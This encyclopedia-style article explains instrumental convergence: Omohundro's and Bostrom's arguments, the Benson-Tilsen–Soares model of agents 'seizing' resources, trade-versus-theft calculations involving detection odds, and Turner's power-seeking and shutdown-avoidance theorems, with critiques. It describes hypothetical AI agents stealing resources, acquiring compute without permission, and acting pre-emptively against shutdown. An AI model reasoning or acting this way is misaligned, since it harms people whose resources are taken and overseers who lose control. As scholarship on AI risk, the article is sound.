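# Resource acquisition by AI systems and instrumental convergence

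## Why almost any goal seems to call for more resources

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that AI agents with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, because a few things help with nearly any goal. Acquiring resources is the usual example. An agent that translates novels and one that searches for antibiotics have unrelated goals, but both would get further with more money and computers. Researchers set out the argument in its modern form between 2008 and 2012, well before general-purpose AI systems could browse the web, run code and pay for things. Now that such systems exist, researchers can compare the argument with what agents have done.

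### Agents, goals and resources

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, running code or making payments, to reach a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) gave nearly the same definition and added that any system with a goal faces "the same kinds of pressures" regardless of its internal design, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or a genetic algorithm.

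An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, as a student might take a summer job to pay for a degree.

A resource is anything that widens what an agent can do. For present-day agents the main ones are money, computing power (compute) and data, and each can be used to get the others. An agent can spend money to rent compute from a cloud provider or buy access to databases. With more compute, it can run for longer or run several copies of itself at once, and those copies can write software or answer customers' emails for pay. Data can be sold, and it also helps an agent use money and compute more efficiently. An agent with a good record of past prices wastes less money, and one with the right reference material reaches an answer in fewer attempts. Because an agent short of one resource can often get it through another, somebody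 who watches an agent accumulate money learns very little about what the money is for.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described how a rational agent would shift resources among its parts until one more unit did the same amount of good in each. The same reasoning applies to a budget. If another dollar of compute would help more than another dollar of data, the agent should buy compute until it no longer would.

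### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's thesis

In an early version of the argument, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs faster. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, so the example shows how a goal that has nothing to do with resources could still give a machine a reason to acquire them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces the speculation to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, while the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names Minsky only as a possible origin.

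On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* compared the result with a later version of Minsky's story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof runs to 17 million lines of code but required far less hardware than that, so Minsky's example was a poor guide to how much compute this theorem would take. His reasoning still holds, because the imagined machine could not know in advance how much compute it would need, and having more would have raised its chances of success regardless.

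Omohundro (2008) turned the intuition into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. The paper uses "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and illustrates them with a chess-playing robot. In the 2013 version, the robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and this one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot ranks its possible actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. It needs compute to run its algorithms, and more compute improves its play. Money would buy chess books and tutors. An action that brings in compute or money therefore scores higher than an otherwise equal action that does not, so acquiring compute and acquiring money become subgoals of the robot, although its builders specified neither.

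The same utility function explains why Omohundro thought the robot dangerous. It counts only chess wins, so it doesn't penalize breaking into a computer or robbing a bank for being wrong. The robot would choose between such actions and honest ones solely by how much good chess it expected each to yield. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting what others hold. He adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because they serve it for longer and whoever reaches them first can keep others away.

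All this assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility. In the earlier talk, Omohundro argued that competition pushes agents in that direction. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money on every leg and ending up no better off, and rivals can exploit the pattern. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws before anyone found them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave less weight to a related argument about inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that seldom meets clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent. Even for an agent that isn't a perfect maximizer, the case for acquiring resources probably holds in a weaker form, since the agent can still work out that money would help.

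Bostrom's paper gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The thesis is that several such values exist, and Bostrom concludes that they are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Resource acquisition is one, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning and better technology.

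That wording contains one claim about usefulness and another about behavior, and the second does not automatically follow from the first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later proved a version of the argument for a simple mathematical model, while the philosopher Thorstad challenges the use of the thesis in arguments about AI risk in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Bostrom claimed less than readers sometimes suppose, because even where the instrumental reasons apply and the agent recognizes them, they do not show which actions it will take.

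Bostrom also had doubts about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return but do it to avoid trouble. An AI would likewise acquire resources for practical reasons, without needing to be greedy.

Bostrom counts time, space, matter, free energy (energy that can do useful work) and compute as resources. He says little about money because his paper mainly considers a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would have little need to buy anything. An agent in today's economy, however, would ordinarily need money to get most of these resources, so it is closer to Omohundro's robot, which has chess tutors to pay.

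A superintelligence could have a use for more resources even after it seems to have enough. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but as long as checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other action scores higher, stopping is never the better choice. The mathematicians who verified Alpöge's proof ran it through several proof-checking programs and then announced that it was valid, presumably because they had other goals to pursue, whereas the paperclip agent has only one.

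### Three agents and a budget

The argument is easier to judge with more ordinary goals. Suppose an agent's task is to translate out-of-copyright books into as many languages as possible. More compute would let it draft more books each week and go over difficult passages twice. With more money, it could pay native speakers to catch its mistakes. Collections of texts that already exist in two languages would improve its work in less common languages.

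A second agent must find out which of a few hundred candidate drugs work. Random error in a trial shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the error takes four times as many patients, and each patient costs money. Extra compute also helps, because it lets the agent discard weak candidates in simulation before anyone pays for a trial.

The third agent plants trees. Suppose it has $10,000, each seedling costs $2 to plant, and 60% survive. It can plant 5,000 trees, and 3,000 will live. If a $1,000 soil survey would raise survival to 80%, the agent could afford only 4,500 seedlings, but 3,600 would live, so the survey is worth buying. If the budget doubled and one survey still covered all the ground, 7,600 trees would live, more than twice the 3,600. With a budget of only $2,000, the survey would be a mistake, because 400 trees would live with it and 600 without it.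 The break-even budget is $4,000.

All three agents do better with a larger budget, even though none has a goal that mentions money, and the tree planter gets more out of each dollar as its budget grows. Acquiring money is "convergent" in the sense that it helps agents with different goals, so it would be hard to tell from the accounts alone which of the three cared about trees.

### When the argument applies

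The argument holds only if the agent can still advance its goal, the resource would contribute more to that goal than getting it would use up, there is time left to use it, and no rule the agent cares about forbids getting it.

The argument fails most plainly when an agent has no use for more of a resource, as when a tree planter has filled all its land and needs no more seedlings. But the paperclip example shows that the argument fails less often than one would think, because an agent can nearly always use more resources to become a little more certain that it has succeeded.

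In practice, the difficulty and expense of acquiring resources matter more. Bostrom concedes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find the investment not worthwhile, and the tree planter with $2,000 is a small example. An agent running on a company's servers also loses time on its task when it pursues more resources, and it risks being noticed and shut down.

Time matters because an agent with an hour to finish gains nothing from a server that becomes available tomorrow. An agent that starts late may also find that others have already taken the available resources. Bostrom also mentions an agent that discounts the future so steeply (counts later benefits for so much less than present ones) that investment looks pointless. Steady discounting does not by itself make an agent stop acquiring resources at some later date. It affects the decision through the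 delay between paying for a resource and benefiting from it. If the whole purchase lies in the future, discounting shrinks the cost along with the benefit, so the comparison between them stays much the same.

The condition about rules applies only if the agent cares about the rule. Bostrom allows that an agent might have a final value that requires it to abstain from certain means, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly expect an agent to take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. If the agent gives no weight to a law, as with the chess robot, the law can still restrain it, but only through the cost condition, because of the likelihood and consequences of getting caught.

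Many everyday tasks fail at least one of these tests. An agent booking a restaurant table for four, for example, would gain little from running on a second server. The thesis arguably applies most to agents with long, open-ended tasks and some freedom in how they carry them out.

### By what means, and on whose account

An AI system can acquire resources by licit or illicit means. Licit acquisition is lawful and permitted, as with a sale, wages or a gift. Illicit acquisition is theft, fraud or use without permission. The translating agent acquires money licitly if it sells its translations as e-books with its operator's approval. Running its drafts overnight on a university's computers without permission would be illicit, even though no money changes hands.

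The other distinction is between assigned and own-account acquisition. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to raise this month's sales has assigned it the job of bringing in money. The drug-testing agent has instructions only to rank compounds, though it is free to use outside services. If it applies, without being asked, for the computing credits that a cloud provider offers to researchers, it is acting on its own account, gathering a resource as a means to a different goal.

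Whether an agent was asked to acquire resources does not determine whether its methods are lawful. The application for credits is honest, even though no one asked the agent to make it. The shopkeeper did ask for more sales, but the shop's agent might raise them fraudulently by writing fake reviews.

Own-account acquisition is the kind that instrumental convergence predicts. When the shopkeeper asks for more sales, the request explains why the agent pursues money, whether or not the thesis is true. Bostrom's thesis is that an agent will probably pursue a resource even when its goal doesn't mention it. The drug-testing agent's unasked application fits that pattern, and similar moves by agents with quite different tasks would be stronger evidence. Assigned acquisition is relevant because it shows how good agents are at getting resources, and the better they are at it, the more often the cost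 condition holds.

The thesis predicts that agents would seek resources, not that they would steal them. How an agent gets them depends on the drawbacks of each method and on which rules the agent cares about. The line between acquiring resources for an assigned task and acquiring them on the agent's own account is not always sharp. A user who asks for a profit has arguably asked for some working capital too, and an agent that borrows to buy stock is still doing its job. But if it uses the revenue to rent extra servers for itself, and nothing in the task called for them, it has begun to acquire resources on its own account.

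## A formal model of when an agent trades and when it takes

An agent that has a reason to acquire resources still has to choose between buying them and taking them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled that choice mathematically, with an agent that adopts whichever plan scores highest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, announced the work in *New paper* (2015), when Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley and Soares ran MIRI. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems in this area build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The 2016 model matters here because Benson-Tilsen and Soares used it to answer people who expected capable AIs to cooperate. They admit that the theorems are easy to prove, so most of the interest lies in the assumptions.

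### A world of regions

The model divides the universe into n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ, and at every time step the agent chooses one action for each region. A region's current state and the action chosen for it determine its next state. For a superintelligence, a region might be a planet. For the translating agent of the previous section, one region could be its library of finished translations and another a university's computer room.

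The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, machines or know-how. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions, and the share it assigns to region i, written Rᵢ, determines what it can do there. Some actions use up their share, some return it, and some return more. The agent's next pool is what it held back plus what the regions return.

A strategy specifies the agent's actions and allocations in every region from start to finish. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources that its next actions require. Each region has its own utility function, and the agent's total is their sum:

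U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent adopts a feasible strategy with the highest total, and only the final state counts, so delay does not in itself lower the total. The agent also acts in all regions at once, so work in the computer room does not distract it from the library.

Regions affect one another only through the shared pool. This lets Benson-Tilsen and Soares distinguish an agent that values a region for its own sake from one that values it for what it supplies. They call an agent indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state. If the translating agent is indifferent to the computer room, its only reason to act there is to obtain something it can use elsewhere.

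### Cheap lunches and three theorems

A null action in region i returns no resources beyond the share it received, though it may still change the region for better or worse. A non-null action adds new resources to the pool.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it received and at least one action is non-null. If the plan needs no starting resources, it is a "free lunch". For the translating agent, using computers that stand idle and unlocked overnight would be a free lunch. If using them required a password that the agent already had and would keep afterward, it would be a cheap lunch.

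Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since panels take energy to build and later return it. Read strictly, however, their definition requires every time step to return everything put into it, so a panel qualifies only if it returns the energy used to build it within one step. An ordinary purchase does not qualify, because the money spent is not returned. The theorems therefore cover resources that an agent can get while giving up almost nothing. Anything that requires giving up more has to be analyzed case by case.

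Theorem 1 applies to an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy. If region i offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources the strategy leaves idle or already assigns to region i, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The proof starts with an optimal strategy that draws nothing new from region i and replaces its actions there with the cheap lunch. The lunch returns everything it borrows, so the other regions never run short and end up as before. Because the agent doesn't value the state of region i, its total is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal. A free lunch borrows nothing and is compatible with any strategy, whatever the agent's goal.

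So far the agent has no reason to prefer the lunch, but Theorem 2 shows when it would have one. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without using resources from region i. Suppose a better plan b exists for those regions, so that U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources b needs. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. Because the agent is indifferent to region i, that region adds the same constant c to the agent's total whatever happens there. Plan b together with the lunch scores U(b) + c, while a strategy with only null actions in region i scores at most u + c.

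Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ, which is the most that the state of region i can matter to the agent. If the other conditions hold and

U(b) > u + Δᵢ

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. The proof assumes the worst. Even if the lunch leaves the region in its least valued state, the agent scores at least U(b) + min Uᵢ. That exceeds u + Δᵢ + min Uᵢ, which equals u + max Uᵢ, and no strategy that draws nothing from the region can beat that figure.

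Suppose the translating agent cares somewhat about the researchers who use the computer room, but never more than it cares about 40 translated books. If the machines would let it translate 50 more books, it will use them despite this concern. If they would add only 30, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will use them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call all this "seizing" resources, but they define seizing as taking actions that enlarge the agent's pool. Working for the university in exchange for computer time would therefore count as seizing, and so would breaking in. The theorems establish that the agent will get something out of the region but, like Bostrom's thesis, don't establish whether it will do so honestly.

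### Four bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. A bit can be 1, 0 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

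A very small example has two regions. Region h, where people live, starts with a 1 and a 0, and region g starts with two 0s. The agent starts with no energy. It values each 1 in g at 1 and each 1 in h at w. No plan can end with more than two 1s in total, so the agent is in effect choosing where to put them.

| Plan | Final h | Final g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn both bits of h, flip both bits of g | X X | 1 1 | 2 |
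| Leave h alone, burn one bit of g and flip the other | 1 0 | X 1 | 1 + w |
| Burn one bit of g, flip the 0 in h | 1 1 | X 0 | 2w |

If the agent is indifferent to h, then w is 0. The agent scores 1 without touching h and 2 by burning everything there, so it burns everything, even if it doesn't dislike the people in h. Soares later made the same point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online companion, attributes the danger of such a machine to indifference rather than malice.

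When w is below 1, the agent still burns h's bits, because 2 is more than 1 + w. When w is above 1, the last plan is best, so the agent spends part of g to improve h. Leaving h alone is never the single best plan, and it ties with the others only when w is exactly 1.

Theorem 3 covers only part of this range. Here u is 1, U(b) is 2, and the state of h can matter by at most 2w, so the condition is 2 > 1 + 2w, or w < ½. When w is between ½ and 1, the agent still burns h. The theorem doesn't cover those cases because it allows for a strategy that gets 1 from g and also ends with two 1s in h, and no such strategy exists.

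When w is above 1, the agent gives h two 1s, but whether this is good for h's residents depends on what they value. If they valued the pattern of one 1 and one 0, the agent has destroyed it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to be the usual outcome, since human preferences are complicated and an agent's preferences would probably be independent of them. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that nothing in the theorems supports that expectation. The designers choose the weights, and they could easily give h a large one, in which case resources would go to the people.

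Thorstad also suggests bounding the agent's utility, which might help. In the model, if the agent could never gain more than 100 units of utility elsewhere, and taking anything from h always reduced its utility by 101, no theft would be worthwhile. That seems right, but the designers would still have to specify what counts as taking. Setting w high is easy when the world consists of bits, but it is harder to write down what the residents of a real region would mind losing.

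### The case for trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were responding in part to writers who had argued that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a 2007 book, Hall appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give Joe 12 widgets for all eight. You end the day with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Hall concludes that AIs would benefit from trading with people even after becoming far more productive than them.

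Hall gives two other reasons for AIs to be honest. An AI with no natural lifespan would have to hide a crime forever. AIs could keep much more detailed records of one another than people do, and cooperate only with those that had behaved well. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates a similar argument from 2008. Waser says any intelligence with enough foresight would realize that disregarding others works only until they gather "pitchforks and torches".

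Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept part of this. Their agent trades as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force or other means. None of the paper's theorems involve trade, and the prediction follows from the agent choosing the best strategy available. They think it is reasonable to expect a machine to trade if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A stronger one might gain far more by rearranging the human region than by trading with the humans in it.

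The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses a numerical example to compare what an AI gains by trading with what it gains by taking. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs five joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI swaps two hamburgers for a video, it saves 10 joules. But it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on that one. The AI is better off trading than having no contact, but it would gain a thousand times as much by taking the energy, unless taking it required a lot of resources.

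This shows what Hall's widget example leaves out. Comparative advantage shows that both parties do better by trading than by staying isolated, however unequal they are, but it does not compare trade with theft. Hall's points about records and punishment do apply to theft, but they depend on how strong the parties are. Hall acknowledges that AIs may differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources could remove the pressure to reciprocate.

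### What taking costs

For a real agent, taking resources is better than trading for them only if the extra gain outweighs the effort of taking them, the expected punishment and the loss of future trade. The model includes these factors only if someone builds them into how regions respond. It represents other agents as parts of a region whose behavior the agent can already predict, so a police officer would be modeled in the same way as the weather. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this is a crude way to represent other agents.

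Adding a court to the four-bit universe changes the result. Suppose the court detects the burning of h with probability p and then wipes out both bits of g. Burning h now has an expected score of 2(1 − p), against 1 + w for leaving h alone. When w is below 1, the agent steals only if

p < (1 − w)/2

Deterring an agent with no concern for h takes a detection rate of one half. At w = ½, one quarter is enough. The effects of law and partial concern add up, so an agent might leave other people's property alone even if it falls well short of respecting that property for its own sake.

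Some victims are also harder to take from than others. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) modeled a "jungle" economy in which the stronger party can take everything the weaker one has. An AI that is stronger than everyone else and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything, much as in the 2016 model. Gans then assumed that gaining strength uses up resources. The AI still takes everything if each additional person it could overpower holds more resources than the extra strength uses up.

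Otherwise the agent may rob some people and trade with the rest. Suppose everybody holds 10 units, and the agent must spend one unit to overpower the weakest person, two more to overpower the next weakest, then three more, and so on. The agent gains by robbing the nine weakest, breaks even on the tenth, and must trade with everybody else. This mixture seems more realistic than a world of pure trade or pure theft. An agent can steal without being stronger than humanity if it can find one target that holds more than the agent would spend to rob it.

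Victims and bystanders can retaliate without a court, as Waser's villagers do. How far this deters an AI depends on their means. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports Joshua Fox's argument that an agent has an instrumental reason to be benevolent only because others can monitor, punish and reward it, and that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. Waser replies that many diverse minds outperform a single immense one, so sociability eventually wins even if nobody can threaten the AI. But Waser admits that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and wants to build in moral emotions that it cannot remove, which retreats considerably from the idea that foresight alone would keep an AI honest.

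Reputation is harder to include because, in the model, a theft in one region cannot make sellers in another region refuse to deal with the thief. A modeler could treat a good name as a resource that theft uses up, but theft would then no longer be a cheap lunch, and the theorems would not apply to it. The effect of reputation can be large. An agent that could either steal $600 from a customer once or earn $5 a day from the same customer does better by staying honest if the relationship lasts more than 120 days. But if the agent can always find new customers who haven't heard about its thefts, its reputation gives it little reason not to steal.

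Taking resources also requires attention. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that richer resources elsewhere do not protect a region, because the agent can take from both. They note that a square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million more. Their answer is correct for an agent that acts everywhere at once, but one with limited attention would start with the richest region and might get to the others later.

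Perhaps the model's least realistic assumption is that the agent has unlimited powers of calculation. It always finds the best strategy and knows how each region will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model is not suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. Such an agent might overlook an opportunity to steal, or it might underestimate the risk of getting caught and steal when an all-knowing agent would have traded.

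Neyer (2022), in *Questions about ''formalizing instrumental goals*, thinks the model's assumptions matter more in combination than individually. The agent in the model knows everything, is not made of resources itself, and owns things that never wear out. A real AI would run on processors that fail and depend on chip factories, power plants and the people who run them. It could not be sure which of these it needed, so taking from the wrong region might destroy part of its supply chain. Neyer concludes that looking after other agents may be the safest course. Neyer had worked on data center reliability at Google, where getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably proved very hard.

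In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that this is a good argument against suddenly killing people, but it would not stop an AI from gradually automating their jobs. Donald Hobson thought that an AI would soon stop depending on chips made by humans. Neyer's argument is strongest for today's agents, which can't replace a broken processor by themselves. It also applies to some people more than others, since an agent has reason to keep the power plant running but no comparable reason to avoid taking money from a stranger's bank account.

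### Would stronger AIs still trade?

The economist Garett Jones points out that powerful people and countries already live alongside much weaker ones and mostly trade with them. *AGI & War* finds the argument reasonable but doubts that it carries over to advanced AI. Most of the value of production now goes to human labor, and much less to natural resources and equipment, so killing people destroys their labor, which is the most valuable thing they have, but this would no longer be true if machines did the work.

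World Bank figures that Hall quotes for a different purpose support the first half of this reply. Natural resources made up only about 2% of wealth per person in high-income countries, against 26% in low-income countries. About 80% of the wealth in rich countries was intangible, such as skills and the rule of law, and a thief could take little of it. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* extends the idea to very weak parties. Ants could clean pipes or chase other insects out of crops, and people might well trade with them for this work if they could, because attacking the ants would not get it done. An AI that wanted services would similarly have a reason to trade for them.

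Force can still obtain some services. Ngo reminded Neyer that many rulers have used slavery to get cheap labor. European settlers in the Americas often took land by conquest even though they could buy large tracts of it for small quantities of manufactured goods.

Conflict also wastes resources, which gives both sides a reason to settle. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AIs with the wrong goals would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. The argument assumes that each side can hurt the other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* reaches a less hopeful conclusion, even for AI with roughly human abilities. It uses a bargaining model, in which two sides fight only if something prevents them from agreeing on a split that would spare both the losses of fighting. They may disagree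 about who would win, since an AI's capabilities are hard to measure. They may also be unable to trust each other's promises. If people expect an AI to be much stronger next year, they have little reason to trust its promise to keep sharing the profits and may prefer to shut it down now, which gives the AI a reason to act first if it foresees this.

Gans offers a more unusual argument for trade. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips can become powerful only by switching on a second AI that specializes in accumulating power. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and could take its resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip maker would face the same control problem that people face with AI, so it would leave the specialist off. It would then be too weak to take resources and would have to get them through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off for its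 existence.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI cannot strengthen itself directly. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. If an agent learned to break into computers while doing its own task, for instance, there would be no second AI to threaten it.

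## Whether a useful resource will actually be pursued

A bigger budget would help the tree planter, but it might not try to get one. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad separates the usefulness claim in Bostrom's thesis from the pursuit claim, which is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the useful things. Arguments that power-seeking AI will end in disaster also depend on a catastrophe claim, which is that agents will pursue them to such a degree that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

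Thorstad thinks the step from usefulness to pursuit needs more support than it usually gets. An agent may have several goals and be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for any one of them. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Pursuing a resource also does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Thorstad pursues money by earning a salary. Far fewer people would rob a bank than work for a salary, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

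The bank example depends on scruples, which an AI might lack. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Divergence* that does not. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take, and the attempt might well fail. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the reasoning first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support a dangerous version of the thesis.

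Thorstad considers the catastrophe claim unproved. A common informal argument for it is that people will soon deploy misaligned agents (agents with goals that people did not intend or want), which would seek power without limit. But an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. The argument holds only if the agents give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighs this harm. Thorstad sees no good reason to expect training to go that badly wrong. Several researchers have tried to make a stronger argument using mathematics.

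### Counting the goals that favor more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most goals favor keeping options open. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function, which represents the final goal, gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward.

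Suppose an agent is at a fork. One path leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The other leads to a second fork, where it can choose B or C and stay there. If the agent cares only about the final outcome, it can rank the three in six ways without ties. A comes first in two of these rankings, so the path to A is better under those two. B or C comes first in the other four, so the path to the second fork is better under those.

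The proof works by swapping labels. Exchanging A and B in any ranking with A at the top gives a ranking with B at the top, and different rankings always give different results. Every ranking that favors the path to A therefore has a partner that favors the other path, and the rankings with C at the top favor that other path too. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements of a reward function. They show that the path with more options gets at least as many votes as the other if its options contain a relabeled copy of the other path's options and the agent can reach neither set by a different route.

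Their measure of power is an average over possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from in this way, the power would be 3/4, and with ten it would be 10/11. Each extra option adds less than the one before, so an agent that already has many has little reason to give anything up for another.

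Even a modest sacrifice can mean that most goals no longer favor pursuing a resource. With the same random values for A, B and C, the path to the second fork is better two thirds of the time if taking it requires no sacrifice. If taking it reduces the value of the outcome by c, the share falls to 2/3 − c + c³/3, which drops below one half when c exceeds about 0.17, roughly a sixth of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes. The claim that most goals favor the path applies to options that require equal sacrifices, but an agent usually has to give something up to get more compute.

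Turner and colleagues apply the theorem mainly to shutdown, which many models represent as a dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more, so most reward functions favor staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents accumulate resources when they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They acknowledge that agents trained for real tasks are rarely optimal and seldom see the full state of the world, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

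Thorstad has a more basic objection to the counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either agents would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In that second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

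The three-outcome example has the same weakness. If a modeler divides A into three versions that differ only in some trivial detail, one of them comes first in three fifths of all rankings, so most rankings now favor the path without a choice. Counting is more convincing when the options differ in ways that agents are likely to care about. Money meets this condition fairly well. A tree planter can spend it on a soil survey or on more seedlings, with very different results, whereas almost anyone would be indifferent between two ways of counting sheep.

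### Where an agent's goals come from

Counting how many rearranged goals favor acquiring a resource predicts behavior only if real agents are about equally likely to have each of those goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect, however, that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

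Thorstad illustrates the objection with a passerby and an old lady who needs help crossing the street. The passerby values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the most attractive choice. It would be absurd to conclude that the passerby had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing and experience made some values far more likely than others. Adding a fourth crime to the list would hardly change that. An AI's training likewise favors some goals over others, but Turner and colleagues' model does not include training.

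But training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two ways it can fail. Developers may reward a proxy, something that usually accompanies what they want but can occur without it. One system that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is perfect. If a green arrow marked the exit of every maze in training, the agent might learn to look for green arrows, and it would then go to the arrow in a maze where the exit was elsewhere.

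The boat and the maze agent each learned a goal close to the intended one, and anyone who knew how the training worked could have guessed at these goals, so neither resembles a random draw from all possible goals. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also suggests that problems may come from goals close to the intended one. Carlsmith lists profit among the simple measures that can serve as proxies, and an agent that learned to value profit for its own sake would want far more money than its developers had in mind. To predict how often agents will seek resources, researchers would have to know which goals training tends to produce, and they cannot learn this from theorems about all possible goals.

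### Which kinds of power can be ranked

Random goals are still useful for representing an observer who knows nothing about what an agent wants. Tarsney (2025) uses them this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and does not claim that real agents will have them. The agents in the model maximize expected utility as they move through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. At each position in the tree, the agent chooses from a set of "lotteries", each of which is a list of final outcomes and their probabilities.

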